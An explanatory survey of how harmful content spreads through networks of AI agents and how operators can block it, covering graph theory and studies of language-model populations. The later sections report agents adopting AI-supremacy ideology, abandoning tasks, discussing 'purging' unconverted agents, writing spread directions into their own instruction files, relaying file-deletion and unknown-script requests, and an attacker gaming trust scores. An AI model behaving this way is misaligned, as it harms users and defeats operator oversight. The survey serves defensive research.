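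Dense networks behave in much the same way even when many links are missing. *Contagious Sets in Dense Graphs* (2015) proves that in a network of n nodes with a threshold θ of at least 2, some set of θ seeds can activate every node if each node has at least (θ − 1)n/θ neighbours. In a network of 100 agents with a threshold of 2 and at least 80 neighbours each, three well-chosen agents are always enough to dominate the network. But even if the operator blocks any 60 agents, two well-placed seeds can activate all 40 that remain, because each of the 40 still has at least 20 neighbours among the others, which is the half that the theorem requires.

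Containing a contagion from every possible seed takes more than a dominating set. It can be done by blocking a vertex cover, a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. As Bao and colleagues note in the integer-programming study, a contagion cannot cross an edge if either end is a blocking node. With a vertex cover blocked, no seed can affect any other node. In the payroll team, the coordinator and notes file together form a vertex cover. In a fully connected network, the smallest vertex cover contains every node but one.

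Removing a vertex cover also ends all cooperation, because the remaining agents have no one to communicate with. Against a contagion with a threshold of 2, the operator can remove slightly fewer agents and leave some connected in pairs, because an agent with only one neighbor can't have two sources. Most operators will want to keep far more of the network and accept that some outbreaks will spread. The protection they get from removing a limited number of agents then depends on the network, which is why the simulations matter.

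### Three recorded networks

The simulations use networks from a public collection at Stanford. AstroPh links astrophysicists who coauthored papers, Enron links people who exchanged emails with the energy company's staff, and Epinions links users of a consumer-review site. The greedy study used AstroPh and Enron, and the integer-programming study used all three.

Bao and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm at ten thresholds, with six minimum numbers of seeds, six values of h, two of k and about 12 budgets. For each number of seeds they generated 100 seed sets. Each set started with a random person and all of that person's contacts. If the set was still too small, they added all the contacts of one of those contacts. Connected seeds make the test harder, because a complex contagion spreads more easily when its sources are close together and share neighbours. The integer-programming study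 used thresholds from 1 to 5 and between 10 and 1,000 seeds, also with 100 seed sets per setting. A single set of blocking nodes was thus tested against outbreaks from many parts of the network.

Small budgets achieved little. Blocking ten people in the Enron network had no visible effect at any threshold. In the integer-programming study, Bao and colleagues estimated that bringing the spread close to zero required roughly 2,000 to 4,000 blocks, or more. The table gives these numbers as shares of each network and shows how far a simple contagion still spread with a budget of 5,000.

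| Network | Nodes | Average degree | 2,000–4,000 nodes as a share | 5,000 nodes as a share | Share reached at θ = 1 from 10 seeds | Share reached at θ = 1 from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroPh | 17,903 | 22.0 | 11–22% | 28% | 49% | 56% |
| Enron | 33,696 | 10.7 | 6–12% | 15% | 45% | 74% |
| Epinions | 75,877 | 10.7 | 3–5% | 7% | 49% | 65% |

A simple contagion reached about half of each network even with a budget of 5,000, so the estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 must mainly apply to complex contagions. The shares are also much larger than the 1% that was enough in the earlier network of 1,000 agents, where a contact passed the output on only one time in five. When transmission is certain, blocking helps only by breaking the network into fragments. More seeds land in more fragments, so the spread in the Enron network rises from 45% to 74% as the number of seeds grows.

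The share of people blocked matters more to an operator than the number. Blocking 4,000 people removes one user in 19 from the Epinions network but more than a fifth of the researchers from AstroPh, and the researchers removed are the best connected ones.

### How much coverage helps

Bao and colleagues conclude that the ordinary dominating set, with k = 1 and h = 1, falls well short of the best blocking performance. One reason is that it runs out of nodes. The smallest ordinary dominating set of AstroPh has only about 2,000 members, so a budget of 5,000 provides no more protection than 2,000. Against a simple contagion with 500 seeds on that network, the ordinary set was the best choice at budgets up to somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000. Larger values of h overtook it only once it had run out of nodes.

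Coverage itself matters against complex contagions. With a threshold of 3 and a budget of 5,000, the spread on both AstroPh and Enron fell steadily as h rose from 1 to 7, though the gains levelled off after about h = 3. The total degree of the blocking nodes similarly changes little between h = 3 and h = 7, so extra coverage beyond that point removes few additional links. Simple contagions behaved differently, and on AstroPh, raising h from 5 to 7 made the blocking worse.

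A greater domination distance generally didn't help. With a budget of 5,000 and ten seeds, a simple contagion reached 49% of AstroPh at k = 1 and 74% at k = 2. Part of this gap arose because the k = 2 set used less of the budget. Blocking 5,000 nodes would have left only 72% of the network for the contagion to reach, so the set must have been smaller than that. On Epinions, the two distances gave almost identical results.

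### Neither method wins throughout

High-degree removal is the usual baseline because it is simple and often works well. In the integer-programming study, dominating sets blocked a simple contagion from 500 seeds better than high-degree removal did on AstroPh and Epinions. When the contagion had a threshold of 3 and started from ten seeds, high-degree removal did better on AstroPh at larger budgets, and the two methods were about equal on Enron.

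In the greedy study, Bao and colleagues compared the methods on AstroPh with a threshold of 2 and on Enron with a threshold of 1. On both networks, dominating sets did better at small budgets and high-degree removal did better at large ones. These results do not fit the rule that the previous four cases might suggest, which is to use dominating sets for simple contagions and high-degree removal for complex ones. The graphs in both studies were also chosen to illustrate the different possible outcomes, so counting wins in them would not show how often each method comes out ahead.

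*Blocking simple and complex social contagions using dominating set heuristics* (Bao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier greedy method to seven recorded networks. It reports that generalising the algorithm beyond the ordinary dominating set is important for good blocking. It also notes that the generalised algorithm includes high-degree removal as a special case, as the argument about large h implies. An operator who can test several values of h on a map of the network, including a very large one, therefore need not choose between the two methods in advance. The best of the resulting rankings will do at least as well in the tests as high-degree removal, because high-degree removal is one of the rankings tested. Whether this holds in a real outbreak depends on how closely the tests resemble one.

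*Block Contagions in Social Networks using Dominating Sets*, Bao's undergraduate thesis on the method, reports a reduction in spread of up to 40%. In the simulations, the effect varied widely with the threshold, the budget and the number of seeds.

### Why the best blocks are hard to find

Finding a smallest dominating set is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and none can exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the integer-programming study found exact solutions on networks with tens of thousands of nodes, although only for distances of 1 and 2. At k = 3, the Epinions network grows to over 520 million links, and just computing its diameter took more than ten days on one machine of a computing cluster.

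Operators who cannot compute the smallest dominating set can use a greedy rule that limits how much larger their set will be. *Dominating sets*, a documentation page for the software library Graphs.jl, gives the rule's approximation factor in the ordinary case as ln(d) + 2, where d is the highest degree in the network. The best-connected person in the Enron network has 1,383 contacts, so the greedy set there is at most about 9.2 times as large as the smallest one. This guarantee does not cover how well the set blocks a contagion.

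In theory, blocking itself is harder. Kuhlman et al., in *Finding Critical Nodes for Inhibiting Diffusion of Complex Contagions in Social Networks*, study how to stop a complex contagion by removing a small number of nodes. They show that it is NP-hard in general even to find a solution within a factor ρ of the best one, however large ρ is. Thresholds help explain why a small mistake can do so much damage. If a contagion can enter a large group only through one node, and the defence overlooks a neighbour that provides the last source that node needs to reach its threshold, the contagion can spread through the entire group.

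Unless P = NP, the result rules out an efficient method with a guarantee for every network, but other methods may still usually work. Kuhlman et al. also developed heuristics, practical rules without such guarantees, and found that they performed well on the Epinions, Wikipedia and Slashdot social networks. An operator with a map of an agent network should therefore give more weight to simulated outbreaks on that map than to the worst case. The hardness result is mainly a reason to distrust any product that claims to find the best blocking nodes for complex contagions in general.

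### When the operator knows the seeds

In their simulations, Bao and colleagues choose the blocking nodes before anyone knows where the outbreak will begin. An operator who has traced a harmful output to its source has an easier task. In the nine-node network, for example, an operator who knew the seeds would have picked v5 straight away. When a simple contagion starts from one seed, blocking all of the seed's neighbours is enough to contain it, however large the network is. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, 990 agents have four neighbours each, so four blocks are usually enough, whereas blocking all the hubs takes ten.

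Influence minimisation is the general problem of choosing up to b nodes or edges to block in a network so that the expected spread from a known set of seeds is as small as possible. *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies* studies it under two standard models. In the independent cascade model, a newly affected node has one chance to affect each neighbour, with a set probability. In the linear threshold model, a node becomes affected when the total weight of its affected neighbours passes a randomly drawn threshold.

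The problem is NP-hard under both models. Earlier methods removed each candidate node in turn, simulated the outbreak many times and measured the change, which is too slow on a large network when an operator needs an answer quickly. The paper's AdvancedGreedy algorithm instead samples possible versions of the outbreak and builds a dominator tree for each. Dominator trees have little to do with dominating sets, despite the similar name. A node dominates another if every path from the seed to the second node passes through the first, so blocking a node protects every node below it in the tree. Each tree therefore gives the benefit of every possible block at once in that version of the outbreak.

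When worker 2 is the seed in the payroll team, neither the coordinator nor the notes file is a dominator of worker 1, because a path from worker 2 to worker 1 can run through the other. If worker 1 could read only the coordinator's messages, the coordinator would be its dominator, and blocking the coordinator would save both the coordinator and worker 1.

Under the linear threshold model, AdvancedGreedy is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e − ε, or nearly 63%, of the best achievable reduction in spread, where ε is a small sampling error. This is consistent with the result of Kuhlman et al. because the thresholds here are random. Averaged over the random draws, each affected neighbour raises the chance of adoption a little, so there is no sharp jump at a fixed number of neighbours. The guarantee would not cover agents that always ignore one source and always follow two. For independent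 cascades, the paper offers a heuristic, GreedyReplace, that accounts for the relationships between candidate blocks. In its experiments on real networks, the new algorithms ran about a thousand times faster than the previous best.

Speed matters because the outbreak continues while the operator works. In the firefighter problem, a fire spreads from node to node in turns, and the defender can protect a limited number of nodes each turn. *The Firefighter problem with dynamic defence costs* studies a version in which some nodes cost more to protect than others. One of its test networks records contacts among 60 sleepy lizards, which averaged 10.6 contacts each. On this dense network, defending the best-connected animals worked about as well as, or worse than, defending random ones, while rules that took account of cost did well. The network is a small and unusual test case, but agents also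 differ in how much they cost to block, as the payroll team's coordinator and workers do.

### When an attacker chooses the seeds

An average over 100 random seed sets can hide a few that do severe damage, and an attacker who understands the network will look for those. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks*, model this as a game with two moves. The defender blocks up to k_D nodes. The attacker sees which nodes are blocked, then places up to k_A seeds where they will spread furthest. The defender tries to choose blocks that minimize the damage from the attacker's best reply.

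Computing the attacker's best reply exactly is too hard, so Jia and colleagues replace the full spread with a simpler goal for the attacker, which is to dominate as many nodes as possible. The dominated nodes are the seeds and their immediate neighbours. A few seeds can dominate most of a network. In an email network of 1,005 people at a European research institution, ten well-chosen seeds dominate 689.

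The exact method starts with a short list of attacks and finds the best defence against them. It then finds the best attack on that defence, adds it to the list and repeats until no new attack does better. This was practical only on very small networks, and the tests used 15 to 65 nodes. A faster version lets the attacker place fractions of a seed, which turns the two-move game into a single optimisation problem for the defender. Its results were close to the exact ones.

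On larger networks, even the faster version has to limit the candidates for blocking to the best-connected nodes. Varying the number of candidates allows a direct comparison between optimised blocking and high-degree removal. In a friendship network of 1,858 users of the website Hamsterster, the defender could block 400 people and the attacker could place 30 seeds. With exactly 400 candidates, the method blocks all of them, which amounts to high-degree removal, and the attacker's seeds dominated 210 people. When the defender could choose its 400 from the top 639, the seeds dominated only 155, or 26% fewer. Against an attacker who instead maximised an independent cascade with a transmission probability of 0.4, the larger pool reduced the spread from about 189 people to 133.

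The better defence took nearly ten minutes to compute, compared with about seven seconds for the smallest pool, and even larger pools took too long to solve. It shared at least 161 of its 400 blocks with high-degree removal, since only 239 of the candidates lay outside the top 400. Blocking well-connected nodes in order of degree already gave substantial protection, but choosing carefully among them improved it considerably here.

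Jia and colleagues also tested artificial networks of 64 to 80 nodes, where the advantage of their optimisation depended on the type of network. In networks with a few clear hubs, blocking by degree or a similar measure of importance did about as well, as expected from epidemic theory. In random networks and small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-range shortcuts), the optimisation did better than every simpler rule.

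*Influence is a Matter of Degree* (2010) cites a proof that the smallest set of seeds able to activate an entire threshold network is hard even to approximate. This remains true when every threshold is 2 and no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. An attacker rarely needs the smallest set, though, and the same paper proves that some set of at most Σ min{1, θ/(d + 1)} seeds will activate every node, where θ is the threshold, d is each node's degree and the sum runs over all nodes. For 1,000 agents with a threshold of 2, this upper bound is 100 seeds if each agent has 19 neighbours and 20 seeds if each has 99. Restricting how many others each agent can read from or write to therefore raises the bound, whichever nodes the operator blocks.

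## How an agent's position matters in language-model populations

The simulations on human networks assume that every node responds to the same number of affected neighbours, whatever is spreading. But language models accept some content more readily than other content, draw on earlier exchanges, and reply with counterarguments. Several research groups have therefore placed language models, or simplified copies of their behaviour, on networks to test whether position still matters. Most of this work measures how much an attacker can achieve from a given position, so it gives only indirect evidence about which positions an operator should protect.

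### Overturning an established convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many hostile agents it takes to overturn a convention. The agents play the naming game. In each interaction, two neighbours each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The rules reward agreement only within a pair, but repeated interactions usually lead the whole population to settle on one word.

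Querying a language model for every choice would be too expensive in a large population, so the simulations use policies that several of the same researchers had extracted earlier. They had described each of the 1,365 possible memories to a model and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. The policies come from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, none of which is recent. They cover eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short".

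The study compares four networks. In a fully connected network, any agent can meet any other. In a random regular network, every agent has four neighbours. The remaining two have power-law degree distributions, with at least four neighbours per agent. One has an exponent of 2.5, an average degree of 8.64 and clear hubs with up to 100 neighbours. The other has an exponent of 5 and an average degree of 4.76, and most of its agents have only four or five neighbours.

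To test an attack, Passaro and colleagues start 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, then replace some of them with committed agents, which always use the other word. For each share of committed agents, they run 200 simulations and count how often the population switches. They narrow the range until they find the critical mass, the smallest share that succeeds at least half the time. In experiments with human groups, the critical mass has been about 25%.

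The table shows the median critical mass on the two networks with unequal degrees, taken over all models, word pairs and directions of change. The last column shows how many of the network's edge ends belong to the committed agents, estimated from the degree distributions.

| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Approximate share of edge ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2.5 | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
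| Exponent 2.5 | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Exponent 2.5 | Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | 17% |
| Exponent 5 | Highest-degree nodes | 6.4% | 13% |
| Exponent 5 | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Exponent 5 | Low-degree nodes | 15.4% | 13% |

On the network with clear hubs, an attacker needs about 3% of the agents if it takes the hubs, 16% if it takes random agents, and 35% if it takes the least connected ones. In every condition tested, hubs worked at least as well for the attacker as random agents, and random agents worked at least as well as the least connected ones.

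The share of edge ends hardly varies with position, which suggests that an attack succeeds once committed agents take part in enough of the population's interactions. The simulation picks a random edge for each interaction, so an agent with 100 neighbours interacts 25 times as often as one with four, and fewer committed agents are needed when they are hubs. The medians combine very different models and words, so the share may vary more with position in individual cases.

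If this explanation is right, a hub's value to the attacker is proportional to its degree, whereas in the epidemic models it was roughly proportional to the square of the degree. A committed agent doesn't have to be infected first, so its degree affects only how many agents it can influence. Removing high-degree agents may therefore have a smaller advantage against planted agents than against a message that spreads by itself.

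### What the attack results imply for protecting hubs

Passaro and colleagues test only attacks and don't remove, filter or harden any hubs. Their critical masses are the number of agents an attacker must control, so they can't be used as the number of agents a defender must act on to block the spread. The results still suggest that hubs are the first agents to secure against takeover.

Suppose an operator secures the 250 best-connected agents against takeover, and they otherwise behave as before. Based on the table, an attacker would then need roughly 600 of the next-best-connected agents, instead of 260 agents, to reach the same share of interactions. Securing the top 850 would raise the requirement to about 1,000. Securing more agents makes the attack harder, but the remaining positions never become useless to the attacker.

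Removing hubs might deprive an attacker of its best positions but make the rest of the population easier to tip, because it leaves a sparser and more even network. For Phi-4, with committed agents placed at random, the median critical mass of committed agents needed to displace the population's preferred word was 29% in the fully connected network but only 13% in the network with four neighbours each. GPT-4o showed the same pattern more weakly. For Llama the order was reversed, with 24% in the fully connected network and 31% in the sparse one, so an operator would have to test the model it uses.

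### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The naming game forces a choice between two words, whereas agents discussing a question can become gradually more or less confident. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* describes this process with a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for human groups. Agent i has a belief b_i(t) after round t, which gives a probability to each possible answer. Its next belief is

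b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t).

Here s_i is the agent's initial belief, formed before it hears from other agents. The stubbornness γ_i is the weight the agent keeps on that initial belief. Of the remaining weight, a fraction α_i goes to its current belief and the rest to its neighbours' beliefs. The weights w_ij divide that share among the neighbours and add up to 1.

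Suppose γ is 0.25 and α is 0.5. The agent gives 25% of the weight to its initial belief and 37.5% each to its current belief and its neighbours. If its only neighbour is an attacker that is certain of a wrong answer, the agent's belief in that answer rises from 0 to 0.375 after one round and 0.516 after two, and then levels off at 0.6. This limit is the agent's long-run susceptibility,

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − (1 − γ)α).

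The paper derives how much of the group's final average belief comes from a single attacker whose own belief never changes. With six agents, a ψ of 0.6 and equal weights for all neighbours, the attacker's share is 67% at the hub of a star network, where every other agent communicates only with the hub. Its share is 36% in a fully connected network and 26% at a leaf (an outer node) of the star. As the group grows, the attacker's share falls toward zero in the fully connected network and at a leaf, but at the hub it never falls below ψ.

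Position affects the final outcome only because agents hold on to their initial beliefs. If the other agents have no such attachment (γ = 0), a single attacker that never changes its belief eventually converts every agent connected to it, directly or through others, wherever it is in the network. Moving the attacker from a hub to a leaf then only delays the takeover. Operators therefore benefit from controlling positions only if agents are somewhat stubborn, although too much stubbornness would stop agents from learning from one another.

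### Fitting the model to live agents

To test the Friedkin-Johnsen model, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* ran discussions among four to eight live agents, one of them an attacker, using six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or about which software tool suits a task. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged arguments and reported a probability for every answer. The agents never saw the Friedkin-Johnsen formula, and the researchers fitted its parameters afterwards by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and reported beliefs.

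The fitted model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only through round seven and predicted the last three rounds, it still explained 77% to 97%. Beliefs tend to settle within ten rounds, so the late rounds are easier to predict than a sudden change would be.

The effect of position also matched the theory. In groups of six, the attack success rate averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the fully connected network and 24% with the attacker at a leaf. This rate is the fraction of benign agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly without an attacker. It measures something different from the theoretical shares above, so only the order is comparable. The order was the same across the language models, although their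 overall vulnerability differed a great deal.

### A defence based on trust

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an attacker has less influence if there are more benign agents, if those agents are less susceptible, or if they give less weight to what the attacker says. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* bases a defence on the third. The system's owner occasionally asks the agents questions with known answers and gives each agent a trust score based on its answer before it hears from the others. The owner attaches these scores to the agents' messages and instructs the agents reading them to give more weight to trusted sources.

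In one version, the owner sets each agent's trust score from its accuracy on ten warm-up questions and never updates it. The score is the square of the accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the attack success rate from 19% to 2%. But when an attacker earned a high score by answering the warm-up questions correctly and then exploited it, the success rate rose to 83%. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions reduced this to 35%, still higher than with no defence. The same combination of warm-up scores and updates worked better for Qwen3-235B, with a success rate of 8%, compared with 22% without a defence.

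In theory, the defence is weak against an attacker at the hub of a star. The leaves have no other source, so the hub receives all the weight they give to neighbours, however low its score. The formula for a hub attacker's share therefore doesn't contain the weight w. Live agents can depart from the formula and ignore a source with a low score, but the main results average over all three positions and so don't show how well the defence works at the hub. An operator could give the leaves a second source, so that a low score would reduce the hub's influence.

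Trust scores filter agents by their past accuracy, so they work best when hostile agents are consistently wrong. Worker 2 in the payroll team, by contrast, was reliable until it opened the attacker's web page, so it would have had a high score when it passed the instruction on.

### Chains, stars and denser networks

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of six GPT-4o-mini agents by changing the connections between agents while keeping the number of attackers fixed at one. The attacker spread misinformation, and the table shows the accuracy of the five normal agents after ten rounds of discussion.

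| Network | Factual statements | Common-sense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Cycle | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Complete | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

The chain was the safest network for facts and common sense, and the star was the worst. On factual statements, the attacker reduced accuracy in the star from 95% to 67%. A chain protects agents partly by slowing false claims, which have to pass through several agents to reach the far end, but it slows correct information in the same way.

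Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. On factual statements, the complete network, in which every agent is connected to every other, did better than the cycle, the tree and the star. A false claim reaches every agent in a complete network at once, but so do the normal agents' answers, which can contradict it.

Ranking the star against other networks is also misleading unless the attacker's position is given. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the star was more vulnerable than the fully connected network when the attacker was at the hub, and less vulnerable when the attacker was at a leaf. Operators of star-shaped systems, including most teams with a coordinator, may gain more from securing the hub than from redesigning the network.

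On the maths problems, the networks differed by less than three percentage points, which may be noise. The difference was probably small because agents can check a calculation themselves but often have to take a fact on trust. The type of content also mattered. Yu and colleagues report that misinformation from one agent could mislead a whole group, but that groups tended to resist biased or harmful content because of the models' safety training.

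The two studies differ on the effect of group size. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, adding benign agents generally reduced the attacker's success. In one *NetSafe* comparison, adding normal agents lowered accuracy from about 75% to 71%. Adding agents weakens an attacker's influence only if the new agents keep their own views, because those that quickly adopt the false claim also spread it.

### When the model or the task outweighs position

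Some populations are easy or hard to change wherever the committed agents are placed. Passaro and colleagues found that QwQ-32B populations switched from one word in the "young" and "old" pair to the other only when at least 97% of agents were committed to the change, even if those agents occupied the hubs. For the reverse switch, fewer than 1% of agents were enough in any position. Two conventions in Llama populations collapsed without any committed agents. The network also rarely affected which word agents initially settled on. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network.

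The task can matter as much as the model. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of 12 Llama-3.1-8B agents that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Any agent could meet any other, and the instructions rewarded agents for matching their partner's choice. The researchers then replaced some randomly chosen agents with committed agents that always dismissed the alert.

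Their main contribution is a way to forecast the effect of an attack from records of normal operation. They first measured g(d), the average probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert when d of the five partner choices in its memory are dismissals. If honest agents dismiss with probability m, and k of the N agents are attackers, the chance that any remembered choice is a dismissal is approximately

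φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N.

The number of dismissals in a memory then roughly follows a binomial distribution with five trials and probability φ. Averaging g(d) over that distribution gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next. The forecast is the value of m for which this average equals m.

With four attackers, the forecast dismissal probability was 65.4% and the measured value was 65.8%. The forecasts for two and five attackers were also within one percentage point. A constant guess of 65% would have met the study's accuracy criterion too, but with an average error of about 2.9 points instead of 0.6. Magistrali and Shani forecast the average dismissal probability, not when capture occurs. They define capture as at least 75% of honest agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. Because chance fluctuations can trigger capture, two populations with the same average may reach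 it at very different times, or not at all.

A forecast for a network with hubs would need a separate φ for every agent, based on how often that agent meets attackers. The study provides no evidence on how well this would work. It does show that a clear rule can limit attackers' influence without anyone choosing where agents sit in the network. When the instructions explicitly required escalation because an audit record was missing, six committed agents out of 12 hardly affected the others. Honest agents dismissed the alert about 1% of the time when the attackers gave no reasons, the same as without an attack, and 5% of the time when the attackers argued their case.

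The content of a convention also affects how easily attackers can replace it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game with four language models in fully connected populations, where every agent has an equivalent position. They measured the critical mass needed for every switch between eight words for emotions. In DeepSeek populations, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. This difference is larger than the one between hubs and low-degree nodes in Passaro and colleagues' median results.

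Flint and colleagues turn these measurements into a second kind of network. Its nodes are the conventions, and each directed edge is labeled with the critical mass needed to switch from one convention to another. Attackers can sometimes reach a target convention with less total commitment by first moving the population to an intermediate one, but fewer than 10% of two-step routes have this advantage over the direct switch. A few conventions, which the paper calls gateways, appear on many of these easier routes. Finding a gateway doesn't identify an agent to remove. Blocking one means keeping that convention from taking hold, for example by filtering messages that promote it.

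The two tasks also differ in what happens after an operator finds the attackers. In the security task, Magistrali and Shani replaced the committed agents after 30 rounds, and the population's average behaviour returned close to its original level. In the naming game, a new convention can persist without the attackers. When three words were available and a direct switch was possible, Flint and colleagues found that the committed agents could often stop before the switch was complete and the population would still finish it, so blocking them after that point would not prevent the switch. If 3% of agents were enough to cause the change but reversing it takes 63%, the operator would need to reset most of the population to restore the old convention.

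## Experiments on whether agents adopt and pass on harmful outputs

The naming game and the security-alert task show how a population settles on a word or a decision. To predict how blocking would affect the spread of a harmful instruction, an operator needs the instruction's transmission probability, which combines exposure, adoption and relay. Most experiments on live agents fix one of these stages and measure another, so readers can easily mistake their percentages for transmission probabilities.

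### Attacks that relied on automatic copying

Two studies from 2024 showed how one compromised agent could affect many others. In Agent Smith, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, an image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. Prompt Infection used text instead of an image. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, both attacks spread through memory systems that stored incoming material verbatim, so the software copied the material and nobody had to persuade an agent. Other researchers found strings of characters that a model repeats as soon as it reads them. These strings spread effectively but leave the agent unable to do other work, so agents pass them on but hardly adopt them.

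An operator can weaken such attacks by changing how memory stores and retrieves text, but that helps much less if an agent copies a message because it has come to agree with it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation can lead agents to agree with a message and copy it, first in their team of six coding agents and then in long chains of agents that met in pairs.

### The coding team

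The seed in the coding team could only send direct messages. The other five agents took programming tasks from a queue and could run commands. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the agents learned that their context was about to disappear and had one last turn to record what mattered to them.

The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote the seed's instructions. It rewrote a pool of candidates over about nine generations, and the experimenters kept those that spread best. The results therefore show the effect of optimised messages, which is probably greater than that of an average message. Two of the ideologies were mostly harmless (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

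The harmful ideologies generally spread less well. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but never among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread across models, with one apparent exception. DeepSeek agents exposed to the AI welfare message did not record it in memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's limited ability. Because the researchers judged infection from the memory file, a low infection rate can mean that agents resisted the message or that they failed to record it.

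The grading also lowers the infection totals by leaving out agents that pass on content without adopting it. For the whale ideology, an agent whose notes only retold the seed's story, as something to pass along, scored 1 out of 3 and counted as uninfected. The payroll team's coordinator, which relayed an instruction it never followed, would also have counted as uninfected.

Adoption changed what the agents did, though seldom drastically. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and set up scripts to keep the ideology in place. An agent went as far as sending a network request in support of the ideology in only one of 20 trials. More often, agents discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not adopted it, and agents that had started clean also discussed this among themselves. A hardened agent in such a team might keep its own views but still lose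 the cooperation of the others.

Network structure made a large difference to adoption. In the fully connected layout, the seed could message all five colleagues, and much of the spread came directly from it. In the other layout, the seed could reach only one agent, which could then reach the remaining four. Adoption was low there because this intermediary usually did not pass the message on convincingly. That protected most of the team in most trials, even though no one had hardened the intermediary or filtered its messages. Part of the drop may have occurred because the experimenters had optimised the messages on the fully connected layout.

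### Chains of agents that forget

A message can only travel far if it survives the end of a conversation. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave each agent its own computer environment and erased its conversation after every session. A memory file and an instruction file carried over, and the agent could edit both. The software inserted the instruction file into the agent's system prompt at the start of each session. By default, this file held the standard text of OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

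In each session, an infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns. The clean agent counted as infected if its files then contained both the message and directions likely to make it spread the message the next time it ran. The experimenters ran a fixed number of sessions per hop, divided equally among the agents infected at the previous hop, because following every new infection would have made the number of sessions grow exponentially.

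Four of the messages asked for a concrete action, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread through chains of Gemini 3 Flash and of Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how meetings ended for each place the spreading agent kept the message.

| Where the spreader kept the message | Share of infected agents | Recipient infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | Recipient did not adopt it |
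|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the experimenters | Starting agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file, written there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Some other file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that kept the message outside their instruction file tried to pass it on in less than a third of their encounters. When they did try, the recipient adopted the message in about 55% of cases, compared with 71% when the sender had it in its instruction file. The message's location therefore affected how often agents passed it on much more than how often recipients adopted it. When they woke, agents with the message in another file often missed or dismissed the directions to spread it. Operators might slow an outbreak considerably by preventing agents from editing their own instruction files, even if the agents can still write notes.

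Averaged over both kinds of storage, an agent infected by another agent transmitted the message in about half of its meetings. At that rate, two or three meetings per infected agent would be enough for the number of infected agents to grow. The rate is also above 0.42, the transmission probability at which blocking all ten hubs stopped being sufficient in the earlier network of 1,000 agents. However, the conditions favoured transmission, because the messages had been picked through a long selection process, the agents mostly had no other tasks, and the chains used models chosen partly for their susceptibility.

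One message asked agents to run an installation script from an unknown source. Some agents inspected the script first and did not carry out the instruction exactly as given, but they could still count as infected because their files held the directions to spread the message.

### Immunity in one setting and infection in another

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages. Even the starting agent, which had the message in its own instruction file, refused it, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its instruction file was empty. Both models treated a request for self-replication as dangerous, whatever else the message asked for.

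More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku never passed on a harmful ideology in either setting, but it did spread the request to delete files, which the message presented as tidying up a shared machine. A fifth action, sending secrets to an outsider, had some success among Gemini agents but never spread among Haiku agents, despite repeated attempts to optimise the message. An operator therefore can't infer how likely a model is to pass on one kind of content from its refusal of another.

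Infection also depended on how the agents were set up. Agents with an empty instruction file were easier to infect, but giving an agent a detailed personality did not reliably protect it. One agent playing a pirate stayed in character while it installed the software and saved the message. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents continued with unfinished work and did not pass the message on. When the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network, recipients trusted their partners less and infection fell substantially.

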